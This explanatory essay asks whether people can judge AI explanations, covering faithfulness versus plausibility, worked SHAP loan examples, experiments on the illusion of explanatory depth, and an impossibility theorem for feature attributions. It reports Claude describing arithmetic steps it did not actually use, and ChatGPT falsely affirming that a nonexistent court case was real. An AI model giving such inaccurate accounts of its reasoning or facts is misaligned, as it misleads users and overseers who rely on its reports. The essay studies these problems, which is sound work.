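# Can people judge the quality of AI explanations?

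## What it means to judge an AI explanation

An AI explanation is a chart, picture or passage of text meant to tell a person why an AI system gave a particular output. Demand for such explanations grew with machine learning. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, yet the doctors, insurers and lenders who use them still have to justify their decisions. Researchers in explainable AI have responded with dozens of methods. Whether these methods do any good depends partly on whether readers can tell good explanations from bad ones. This is hard to study because "good" covers several properties, and an explanation can have some of them without the others.

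### Three forms of explanation

A *feature attribution* scores each input feature's contribution to one output. The features may be the entries on a loan application, the words of a review or the pixels of a scan. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is among the most widely used methods. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and approves a quarter of all applicants. For one approved applicant, a SHAP chart starts from the average output, 0.25, then adds 0.375 for a steady income and 0.375 for a clean repayment record to reach 1. For text and images, the usual display is a heatmap, which colours the words or pixels with high scores. A feature attribution is a *post-hoc explanation* because a separate method computes the scores after the model has given its output.

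A language model can also write an explanation of why it gave an answer, called a *model's own explanation*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Anthropic's model Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. The paper suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic some other way.

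*Reasoning text* is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Because the text comes first, the model can use it to produce the answer, but it may not. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model as well as in the text. When Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation in the text, but they found no trace of it inside the model. Their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, so the calculation may still have happened. Someone who sees only the text doesn't have these tools to check it against what the model computed.

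### Four judgements

Suppose a loan officer reads the SHAP chart above and calls it a good explanation. The officer could mean several things, each of which needs its own test: that the chart is faithful to the model, that it helped them understand the model, that it helped them decide whether to lend, or that the model's approval was correct.

*Faithfulness*, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Claude's account of its addition is plausible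 and unfaithful, but harmless. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. This argument assumes that understanding is all or nothing, but an officer who has watched a thousand of the model's decisions partly understands it. The argument is hard to rebut for a reader who has only one output and one explanation.

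Researchers therefore often test faithfulness without human judges. For example, they erase the words that a heatmap marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. Such tests are proxies based on differing assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, so the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts faithfulness as an open validation problem. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, instead of looking for one counterexample that disqualifies it.

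Whether the reader has understood is a fact about the reader, and here too there are two things to keep apart. *Felt understanding* is how well people say they understand a system, usually as a rating. *Tested understanding* is how well they do on a task that requires understanding it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) draws the same line under the names "subjective" and "objective", and its authors expect the two to diverge. (Psychologists know a general version of the gap, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their grasp of how something works until they have to explain it.)

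A common test is *forward simulation*, in which people predict what the model will output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 people this task with a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. Heatmaps over the curves marked the stretch that supposedly drove each decision. In one group, the marked stretch overlapped by only 55% with the stretch that actually drove the decision. Participants in that group correctly predicted 52.5% of the AI's decisions, compared with 50% for guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI works.

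An explanation can help with a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that puts a heatmap over a text, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who see highlighted punctuation become suspicious and reject the answer, so they make better decisions with the heatmap than without it. But the heatmap contains no true information about which words the model used, and some users might become sure that the model relies on content words. The example is far-fetched, but users will do better whenever explanations look a little better on right answers than on wrong ones, so a gain in performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

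The usual failure on the task side is *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Its opposite, underreliance, is rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to work on automation in the 1990s, when Parasuraman and Riley classed "misuse" and "disuse" of machines as opposite failures. Researchers often distinguish overreliance from trust, since trust is an attitude and overreliance is a behavior. A high rate of correct decisions does not rule out overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, points out that people can do well with an accurate system by complying with everything it suggests. If the system is right nine times in ten, people who always follow it will be right just as often without catching any of its mistakes.

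The AI's answer can be right or wrong however good the explanation is. Claude's answer of 95 was right, but its explanation was unfaithful. Conversely, a model might detect pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray. A heatmap that highlights the stamp would be faithful, though the diagnosis may well be wrong. A doctor might dismiss the heatmap as a bad explanation because it looks absurd, when the fault is in the model. Baer and colleagues describe this as an explanation that is right about the model and wrong about the task. Their experiment could not produce such a case because their simulated AI was always correct.

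Studies of AI explanations often mix different kinds of judgement. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that measured people's understanding when they were given explanations. It found that, apart from ratings, every measure tested how well people understood the true answer, the model's answer, or where the two differ. Which of these matters depends on who is reading the explanation. A doctor or loan officer mostly wants the true answer. A rejected applicant who wants to appeal may care more about how the model decides and where it errs, and an auditor needs to know whether its decisions and errors comply with the law. So explanations that help loan officers may not help applicants.

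### Where the question comes from

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers largely assessed explanations by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. The most demanding has experts do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and measures whether the explanation improves their results, for example by helping them catch more errors. This is expensive, but it directly tests what the system is for. A cheaper level uses lay people on simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. The cheapest involves no people and scores explanations by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last level most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated. Baer and colleagues report, however,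 that most work relies on computed scores and that user studies remain comparatively rare.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of simplified tasks for assessing an explanation includes two that measure different things. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, which measures tested understanding. In another task, people see two explanations and choose the one of higher quality, which measures plausibility. The explanation they choose may not be the one that best helps them predict the output.

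Herman (2017) made that worry explicit the same year in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the reader. Cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it counts as persuasion, even if nobody means to mislead. Readers understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are faulty and researchers choose between methods by asking people, an explanation that agrees with the expectations can outscore a more faithful one. Journals then publish the winning methods, other researchers copy them, and the bias builds up without anyone intending it. Herman ran no experiment and did not estimate how strong the effect is, but the argument is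 a reason to distrust, in particular, findings that people *preferred* an explanation.

### A loan model with two interacting features

The lender's chart from earlier shows how a reader can draw a wrong conclusion from an explanation that contains no error. The lender's model approves only applicants who have both a steady income and a clean repayment record. If equal numbers of applicants have both, only the income, only the record, and neither, the model's average output is 0.25. The SHAP documentation works through the numbers for an abstract model with the same structure.

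SHAP introduces the features one at a time, measures how much the average output changes each time, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. For the applicant who has both features, adding income first raises the average by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, because half of the applicants with a steady income get approval. Adding the clean record then raises it by 0.5, to 1. In the opposite order, the clean record adds 0.25 and the income adds 0.5. Each feature therefore scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375.

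A reader who sees "0.25, plus 0.375 for income, plus 0.375 for the record" will naturally conclude that each feature is worth 0.375, and that someone with only one of them would reach 0.625, which is better than even. The table compares that rule with the model.

| Steady income | Clean record | Model's output | SHAP score for income | SHAP score for record | Output the reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
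| Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0.625 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 | 0.625 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.25 |

If the reader takes anything above 0.5 as an approval, the rule is wrong for half of all applicants, while guessing "refuse" every time would be right for three quarters. The chart for a refused applicant in the bottom row is also misleading. It shows two equal, modest penalties, which suggests that fixing either problem would bring the applicant closer to approval, but fixing only one changes nothing.

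Someone who knows SHAP well, and knows that half of applicants have a clean record, would count the lack of a clean record as −0.375 instead of zero. They would calculate 0.25 + 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25 for the second row and correctly predict a refusal. But even this reader cannot tell from the chart that the features work only in combination, because a single score per feature cannot show this.

The scores also depend on a reference point that the chart may not show. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every such method measures a prediction against one. Here the reference was the average over all applicants. If it were instead one applicant with neither feature, income and the record would each get 0.5 for the same approval. If it were an applicant who has the income but not the record, income would get 0 and the record would get 1.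 All three charts are correct, but a reader who saw only the last one might conclude that income is irrelevant.

Real models behave this way too. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a model on the passengers of the *Titanic* and examined why it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. Second class lowered his chances by about 7 percentage points when they introduced his ticket class before his age, but raised them by 48 when they introduced age first. SHAP averages over such orders and reports one positive number for class, which doesn't show that the effect of class depended on his being a child.

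*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures how often this happens. The method compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the applicant's other features. In the loan model, a steady income is worth 0.25 alone and 0.5 alongside a clean record, and SHAP's 0.375 is the midpoint. Oh then labelled features by how they act, for example "standalone" if the other features don't change the effect and "amplified" if they strengthen it. Across eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP scores received different labels. The exact share depends on how large Oh required an effect to be before counting it. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, and the part that came from its combination with other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A customer could not tell from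 the smoking score on their chart which side of 30 it applied to.

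## Psychology experiments on overconfidence in understanding

Someone who misreads a SHAP chart may never find out, because nothing requires them to use what they think they have learned. Psychologists have studied the same problem with zippers, flush toilets and accounts of how the mind works. In some experiments, people rate how well they understand something and then have to explain it. In others, people read and rate explanations written by someone else. Rating someone else's explanation is closer to what a loan officer does with a chart, but the experiments in which people explain things themselves produced the field's central idea, the illusion of explanatory depth.

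### Rozenblit and Keil's protocol

*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth and introduced the procedure that most later studies adapt. According to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale by seeing illustrated sample explanations of a crossbow that showed low (1), middling (4) and high (7) understanding. Without this training, their ratings might fall later only because they had learned what the researchers meant by "understand".

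Participants then used the scale to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the next steps, which covered only four of the 48. Participants first wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a diagnostic question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Finally, they read an expert's explanation. Rozenblit and Keil collected a new rating after each stage, and two after the expert's explanation: how well participants now thought they had understood the device at the start, and how well they understood it after reading.

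Ratings fell when people tried to write the explanation, and stayed below their starting level through the diagnostic question and the comparison with the expert. Only the last rating, of present understanding, went back up. Rozenblit and Keil took this rise as a sign that participants had not simply lost confidence. Reading an explanation also made people feel they understood, but the experiment did not then test whether they did.

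Gaviria and Corredor give the size of the illusion as d = 0.49, which other researchers calculated from two of the 2002 studies. The average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The illusion appeared among students at Yale and at a less selective university. In one version, Rozenblit and Keil warned participants at the outset that they would have to explain some of the items, and ratings still fell, but by less.

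They also ran the procedure on other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell less for the capitals of countries, the plots of films and the steps of a recipe, which suggests that having to produce an answer does not make people equally modest about everything. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, summarize the result as no illusion for procedures and a much weaker one for facts and stories. People who said they knew how to bake cookies could generally explain how, and their ratings stayed about the same.

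*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024) found the illusion for familiar film plots as well, but again not for common procedures. The claim that the illusion is special to causal mechanisms is therefore less secure than it looked in 2002.

### Proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why people overrate their understanding of mechanisms in particular. One is that people confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals turn the back wheel, and may mistake this for something they remember. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

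People also confuse labels with mechanisms. Someone who knows that a watch contains a quartz crystal, and that the crystal "keeps time", can mistakenly think they know what the crystal does. More generally, people who understand the top level of an explanation feel that they understand the levels below it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies this idea to physics, where learners may assume that they understand the underlying mechanism because they understand what they observe.

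The other two causes are specific to explanations. First, a full explanation has no clear end point. People asked for the capital of France know whether they have an answer, but an explanation of how a flush toilet works can always go one level deeper, and nothing signals that it has stopped too early. Second, people get little practice at explaining. They often retell films and follow recipes but rarely have to say how a lock works, so they rarely discover that they can't. These two causes best explain why people overestimate their understanding of zippers more than their knowledge of recipes and capitals.

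Zemla and Corral tested another possible cause of overconfidence, which Rozenblit and Keil had raised and thought minor: people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. For example, someone who can use a ballpoint pen may take the question "how well do you understand how a pen works?" to be about using one. In the first of two experiments, 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices, each shown in a photograph. Half saw the whole device and half saw it opened up or taken apart. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Ratings were higher for the whole device in every case except a spray bottle. In the second experiment, which used no pictures, students who first answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than students who first answered questions about functions.

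A difference of more than a point is large, but it does not show that confusing function with mechanism was the main cause of the 2002 result. Zemla and Corral gave no crossbow training, so many of their participants may have answered a different question from the one intended. Rozenblit and Keil's participants saw an example of a mechanistic explanation before rating anything and still overrated their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with a mechanism. The illusion seemed somewhat weaker for these than for devices, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

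The photographs also complicate the idea that seeing parts inflates confidence. Rozenblit and Keil found higher initial ratings for devices with a larger share of visible parts, but exposing a device's parts in the photographs lowered ratings. Zemla and Corral suggest that the results differ because devices that show most of their parts tend to have fewer of them, and so may really be easier to understand. Their own design avoids this problem by comparing ratings of the same devices.

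Other proposed causes are social. Wilson describes the "community of knowledge" hypothesis, which holds that people fail to separate what they know from what others know. In experiments by Sloman and Rabb, people claimed to understand invented phenomena better when they read that scientists understood them and that the knowledge was accessible. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics people feel they ought to know about, but their 2024 experiment, in which students explained events in their country's history, did not reproduce this. They also describe work by Fisher and Keil, who found that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday topics.

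### Explaining one thing and doubting another

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested whether trying to explain one thing changes how well people think they understand other things. The usual account of the protocol is that trying to explain a zipper reveals the gaps in people's knowledge of zippers, which should not change how well they think they understand snow. In three preregistered experiments, whose plans were published before data collection, participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used only devices. The third mixed devices with natural phenomena, such as how snow forms, and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

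The second and third experiments also had a control group, which copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything and then rated the six items again. The table gives the average fall in points on the seven-point scale, calculated from the ratings that Meyers and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | All items, after copying text |
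|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People's ratings of their own understanding fell for things they had not tried to explain, by at least as much as for the thing they had. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterward, and their understanding of everything else lower. Finding specific gaps in their knowledge therefore can't fully account for the drop. Meyers and colleagues consider two other possible causes, which they note are hard to tell apart unless some kinds of knowledge are immune. People may hold many separate illusions and generalize from one failure to the rest. Or they may have no special illusion about mechanisms, only a general overconfidence that any failed explanation reduces.

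Wilson objected that the design had participants re-rate all six items on a single page, which invites them to compare the explained item with the others. In Wilson's own experiment, 69 students explained six devices, re-rating each one straight afterwards, and then re-rated, one at a time, six more that they had not explained. Ratings still fell further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, so the page layout is unlikely to have caused the result.

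In the 2024 thesis, Meyers combines the two ideas and concludes that a failed explanation shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that item and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The best evidence for the effect on the explained item comes from Meyers's use of ChatGPT to score the explanations. The fall in a person's rating correlated with the gap between how well they had thought they understood the item and how well they explained it, but only for items they had explained. Similarly, explanations with fewer causal links preceded larger falls in one of Wilson's experiments, but the number of links made no reliable difference in a second.

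So the protocol does detect overestimation, but a fall in someone's rating reflects both that and a general loss of confidence. The protocol is also fragile, because the illusion disappeared when Meyers put common procedures on the same list as the other items.

### How much of the drop comes from rating twice?

Wilson discusses another objection, that part of the drop is regression to the mean. Ratings are noisy, so a person who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between.

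Wilson tried to rule out regression to the mean by bringing 133 students back after a week or so. Their ratings of the devices they had explained had risen slightly but were still well below where they started. Wilson takes this as refuting the regression explanation, but regression would also produce a lasting fall. If the first ratings were high by chance, there is no reason for them to be high again a week later.

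Regression to the mean pulls low ratings up as well as high ones down, so it lowers an average only if researchers select items or people with high initial ratings. Meyers and colleagues assigned the item to explain at random, and Wilson had half the students explain the devices that the other half did not, yet the average ratings still fell. Regression could still mislead anyone who looked only at the most confident participants and reported that their ratings fell furthest.

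A more serious problem is that ratings also fell in the control group, where people only copied text. They fell by 0.19 points in the second experiment, about half as much as ratings of the device people had explained. In the third experiment, ratings fell by 0.15 points after copying and 0.21 after explaining, so most of the drop appeared without any explaining. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people often rate themselves higher the first time they are asked, and that they may reconsider when they have more time or assume that a researcher who repeats a question expects a different answer. Rozenblit and Keil's original design had no group that only rated twice, and Meyers and colleagues suspect that repeated rating accounts for some published effects. The illusion is probably real, since ratings fell further after explaining than after copying, but studies without a control group overstate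 its size.

### Scientists' illusions

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists, too, mostly believe they understand more than they do. They think models that predict well make this worse, because successful prediction feels like an explanation of causes. In one of their examples, from the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. They also work through linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data, at length to show how much even experienced users miss.

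In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replied that all scientific explanations are incomplete, so incompleteness does not make understanding an illusion. Heck would reserve "illusion" for narrower cases, such as scientists who ignore contrary evidence or do not realize how limited the scope of their explanation is.

Heck's restriction fits the original experiments better. Participants in the 2002 studies were under an illusion because they had claimed to know more about zippers than they did, and withdrew the claim when they had to support it. Knowing little would not have been an illusion by itself. Shiffrin and colleagues argue from examples and have no comparable measure of what scientists claim. The distinction also applies to readers of AI explanations. A loan officer who knows that a chart leaves things out, and acts accordingly, understands the model incompletely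 but is under no illusion about it.

Shiffrin and colleagues list several illusions, including the recipient's belief that whoever gave an explanation understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. The 2002 protocol provides little evidence about this illusion because its participants mostly produced explanations and did not assess them.

### Judging explanations written by others

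In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of real psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular. Both also had a version that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the argument.

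Adults without training in neuroscience rated good explanations as more satisfying than bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience also raised their ratings, mainly for bad explanations, whose average moved from the unsatisfying side of the scale to slightly on the satisfying side. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience showed the effect too. Experts did not, and they found some good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience added.

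The extra neuroscience remark also made explanations longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. People found explanations more satisfying when they were longer and when they included neuroscience, and each effect held independently of the other. In a second study, people had to choose between a good and a bad explanation shown side by side. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one included neuroscience. A third study found that plain references to the brain had as much effect as technical jargon.

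In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) investigated why neuroscience has this effect. In four experiments with 385 students, irrelevant neuroscience raised the rated quality of both good and circular explanations. Irrelevant material from social science or prestigious natural sciences raised ratings less, so general respect for science is not enough to explain the effect. The researchers suggest that people see the brain as the proper place to look for explanations of the mind. Participants who scored well on analytical thinking were just as susceptible.

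In the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding pictures of brain scans to the text did not make people judge the arguments to be better. Zemla and Corral, however, cite a study by Ikeda and colleagues in which people said they understood a neuroscientific phenomenon better when the material included images of brain activity instead of a bar graph with the same information. Ikeda's participants rated their own understanding rather than the quality of an argument, so a picture may make readers feel they understand more without improving their opinion of the explanation.

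In another study that Zemla and Corral describe, people heard a lecture on how lightning forms. Those whose lecture included interesting but irrelevant asides, such as the number of people lightning kills each year, remembered less of the explanation.

The effect of extra detail seems to depend on the reader. Zemla and Corral cite work by Fernbach and colleagues in which more detailed explanations gave a greater sense of understanding to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but not to people who don't. They also cite a finding by Rhodes and colleagues that people less inclined to check their first intuitions reported more understanding after reading a flawed scientific report. Longer explanations are therefore more satisfying on average, but not necessarily to every reader.

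Väth and colleagues (2024, Royal Society Open Science) found a much weaker allure of neuroscience than the 2008 study did, which gives reason to doubt how strong the effect is. People at every level of expertise, including none, rated good explanations above bad ones.

The last result agrees with the earlier studies, although they became known for the opposite message. Even in 2008, untrained readers could tell good explanations from circular ones, and irrelevant neuroscience narrowed the gap between the two without removing it. Väth and colleagues cast doubt on how much irrelevant detail distorts a judgement that people otherwise make fairly well. If the weaker estimate is right, mentioning the brain should make a bad explanation beat a good one less often than the side-by-side test of 2015 suggested.

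### From zippers and brains to AI models

None of these experiments involved an AI system, and some of their results apply to AI explanations better than others. The result most likely to apply is that people's ratings of their own understanding are poor evidence of how well they understand something, even an object they have used all their lives. Some of the proposed causes also fit AI explanations. A SHAP chart does not indicate what it leaves unexplained about the model, and a loan officer rarely has to say how the lender's model would treat a different applicant. But people are overconfident about household devices partly because the devices are familiar. These experiments do not show whether someone who meets an unfamiliar model would start out more cautious or would trust the chart because they have nothing else to go on.

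Researchers can use this protocol to study AI explanations, as some have done. People rate their understanding of a model, explain how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The work by Meyers and colleagues suggests two precautions. The study needs a group that rates twice without explaining, and researchers should not treat a fall in ratings as proof that the AI explanation was misleading, since explaining how a helicopter works would also have lowered them. Forward simulation is a more direct way to find out what a reader has got wrong about a model.

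The bad explanations in the neuroscience experiments were circular, so a careful reader could find the fault in the text itself. An unfaithful explanation may have no such fault. Claude's account of how it adds numbers, for example, is unfaithful but not circular, and it would pass any test of quality that these experiments used. Untrained people's ability to rank good explanations above bad ones is therefore evidence that they can judge reasoning, but not that they can judge faithfulness.

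The results on length and irrelevant detail matter most when researchers compare explanation methods by asking people which they prefer. A method could win just because its explanations are longer, so a fair comparison has to match the explanations for length. This is easy to overlook with language models, which can produce a paragraph as readily as a sentence.

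## What a reader can and cannot infer from an explanation alone

Without other information, a reader cannot infer from an explanation that the model works as described, or even that its answer is right. Faithfulness depends on how the explanation relates to the model, and the reader has only the explanation.

### Two models with the same explanations

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 using only their income, and equal numbers of applicants earn each of the five incomes in the table. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the model's output minus its average output. Both models below have an average output of 0.5.

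| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B | SHAP score, model A | SHAP score, model B | Does the reader see this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Yes |
| $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Yes |
| $40,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | No |
| $50,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Yes |
| $60,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | No |

A reader who sees only the three marked cases cannot tell which model the lender uses, because both models give the same outputs and SHAP scores for those cases. The reader therefore cannot tell the applicant on $50,000 whether a raise to $60,000 would help, because it would increase the output to 0.9 under model A but reduce it to 0.4 under model B. Reading the charts more carefully would not resolve this, since they are correct for both models.

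A reader who knows about lending would guess model A, because model B is odd. That guess may be reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of lenders, not on the charts. It would be wrong when the model has learned something odd, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Seeing more cases would also help, but a real model has far more possible inputs than anyone could look at.

A language model's own explanation is even less closely tied to the model's workings, since no separate method computes it from them. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such an explanation is just another output, generated word by word like the answer. Sarkar concludes that it cannot reflect how the model produced the answer, because the model has no access to that information. Whether models have any such access is an empirical question, so argument alone cannot establish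 this conclusion. But because the model generates the explanation the same way as the answer, the explanation deserves no more trust. In an example Sarkar cites, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it, but the case did not exist.

### A convincing explanation as evidence for the answer

Many readers care more about whether a model's answer is right than about how the model works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a convincing explanation should change their minds. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gives convincing explanations for 720 of the right answers (90%) and 60 of the wrong ones (30%). So 720 of the 780 convincingly explained answers are right, or about 92%. An unconvincing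 explanation should change readers' minds more, since only 80 of the remaining 220 answers are right, or about 36%.

Now suppose the system improves until it gives convincing explanations for 90% of wrong answers, the same share as for right ones. It then produces 900 convincing explanations, 720 of them for right answers. A convincingly explained answer therefore has an 80% chance of being right, the same as before anyone read an explanation, though the reader may feel more sure of it. If a reader accepts every convincingly explained answer, the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right) rises from 30% to 90%.

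The ratio between the two rates is what matters, and it was three to one before the improvement and one to one after it. A reader cannot see this ratio in an explanation and can only estimate it by finding out later which answers were right. A loan officer learns this slowly, as borrowers repay or default, but nobody ordinarily learns whether an explanation was faithful. Even a high ratio is not evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's invented punctuation heatmap shows.

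Developers often improve explanations by keeping the ones that people approve of. In the original example, 140 of the 220 answers without a convincing explanation are wrong, so most of the approval developers can still gain is for wrong answers. Suppose the system drafts five explanations of each answer and shows the most convincing one. If each draft independently has the same chance of convincing people as before, almost every right answer gets a convincing explanation, but so do 83% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to 83%, and with ten drafts the probability hardly rises at all.

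Nobody in this example intends to deceive. The decline would be slower with real drafts, which would not be independent because some wrong answers are hard to defend in any words. Selection could even help the reader if getting the answer right were the easiest way to produce a convincing explanation. To find out whether it does, researchers have trained language models on people's approval.

Selecting explanations that people approve of can also make them look faithful when they are not. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the words highlighted for a model match those people highlighted. If developers tune a method on this score, it will tend to highlight the words a person would have relied on, even if the model used different ones. The paper therefore treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical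 issue.

Some evidence suggests that more plausible explanations tend to be more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the plausibility of explanations by various language models, and its ratings correlated with a measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, and no people rated the explanations. The correlation also seems to reflect differences between models, with larger ones writing better explanations. That would help someone choose between models, but not decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

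### An impossibility result for feature attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs like the two loan models exist for a wide range of questions about a flexible model. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

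The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case being explained, and some of the reference data lies outside the range the reader is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

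Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the case, there is a model that has both. In the loan example, model B's output is lower than model A's at $60,000 and higher by the same amount at $40,000, so the two models have the same average and the reader sees the same SHAP scores. More generally, someone can alter a model far from a case until the score takes any chosen value, without changing what the model does near the case.

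A reader who has only the scores for one case has no reliable rule for interpreting them. Any rule, such as "if the score for income is positive, a raise will help", has one guaranteed success rate when a raise would help and another when it would hurt. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip already achieves by guaranteeing 50% on each.

A score near zero also doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Model A uses only income, yet the income of the applicant on $40,000 gets a score of 0 because the model's output for that applicant happens to equal the average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that a rule about who could enrol had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

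The theorem covers only guarantees, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often the scores mislead in practice. They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared the effect the scores implied with the actual effect of changing a feature slightly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

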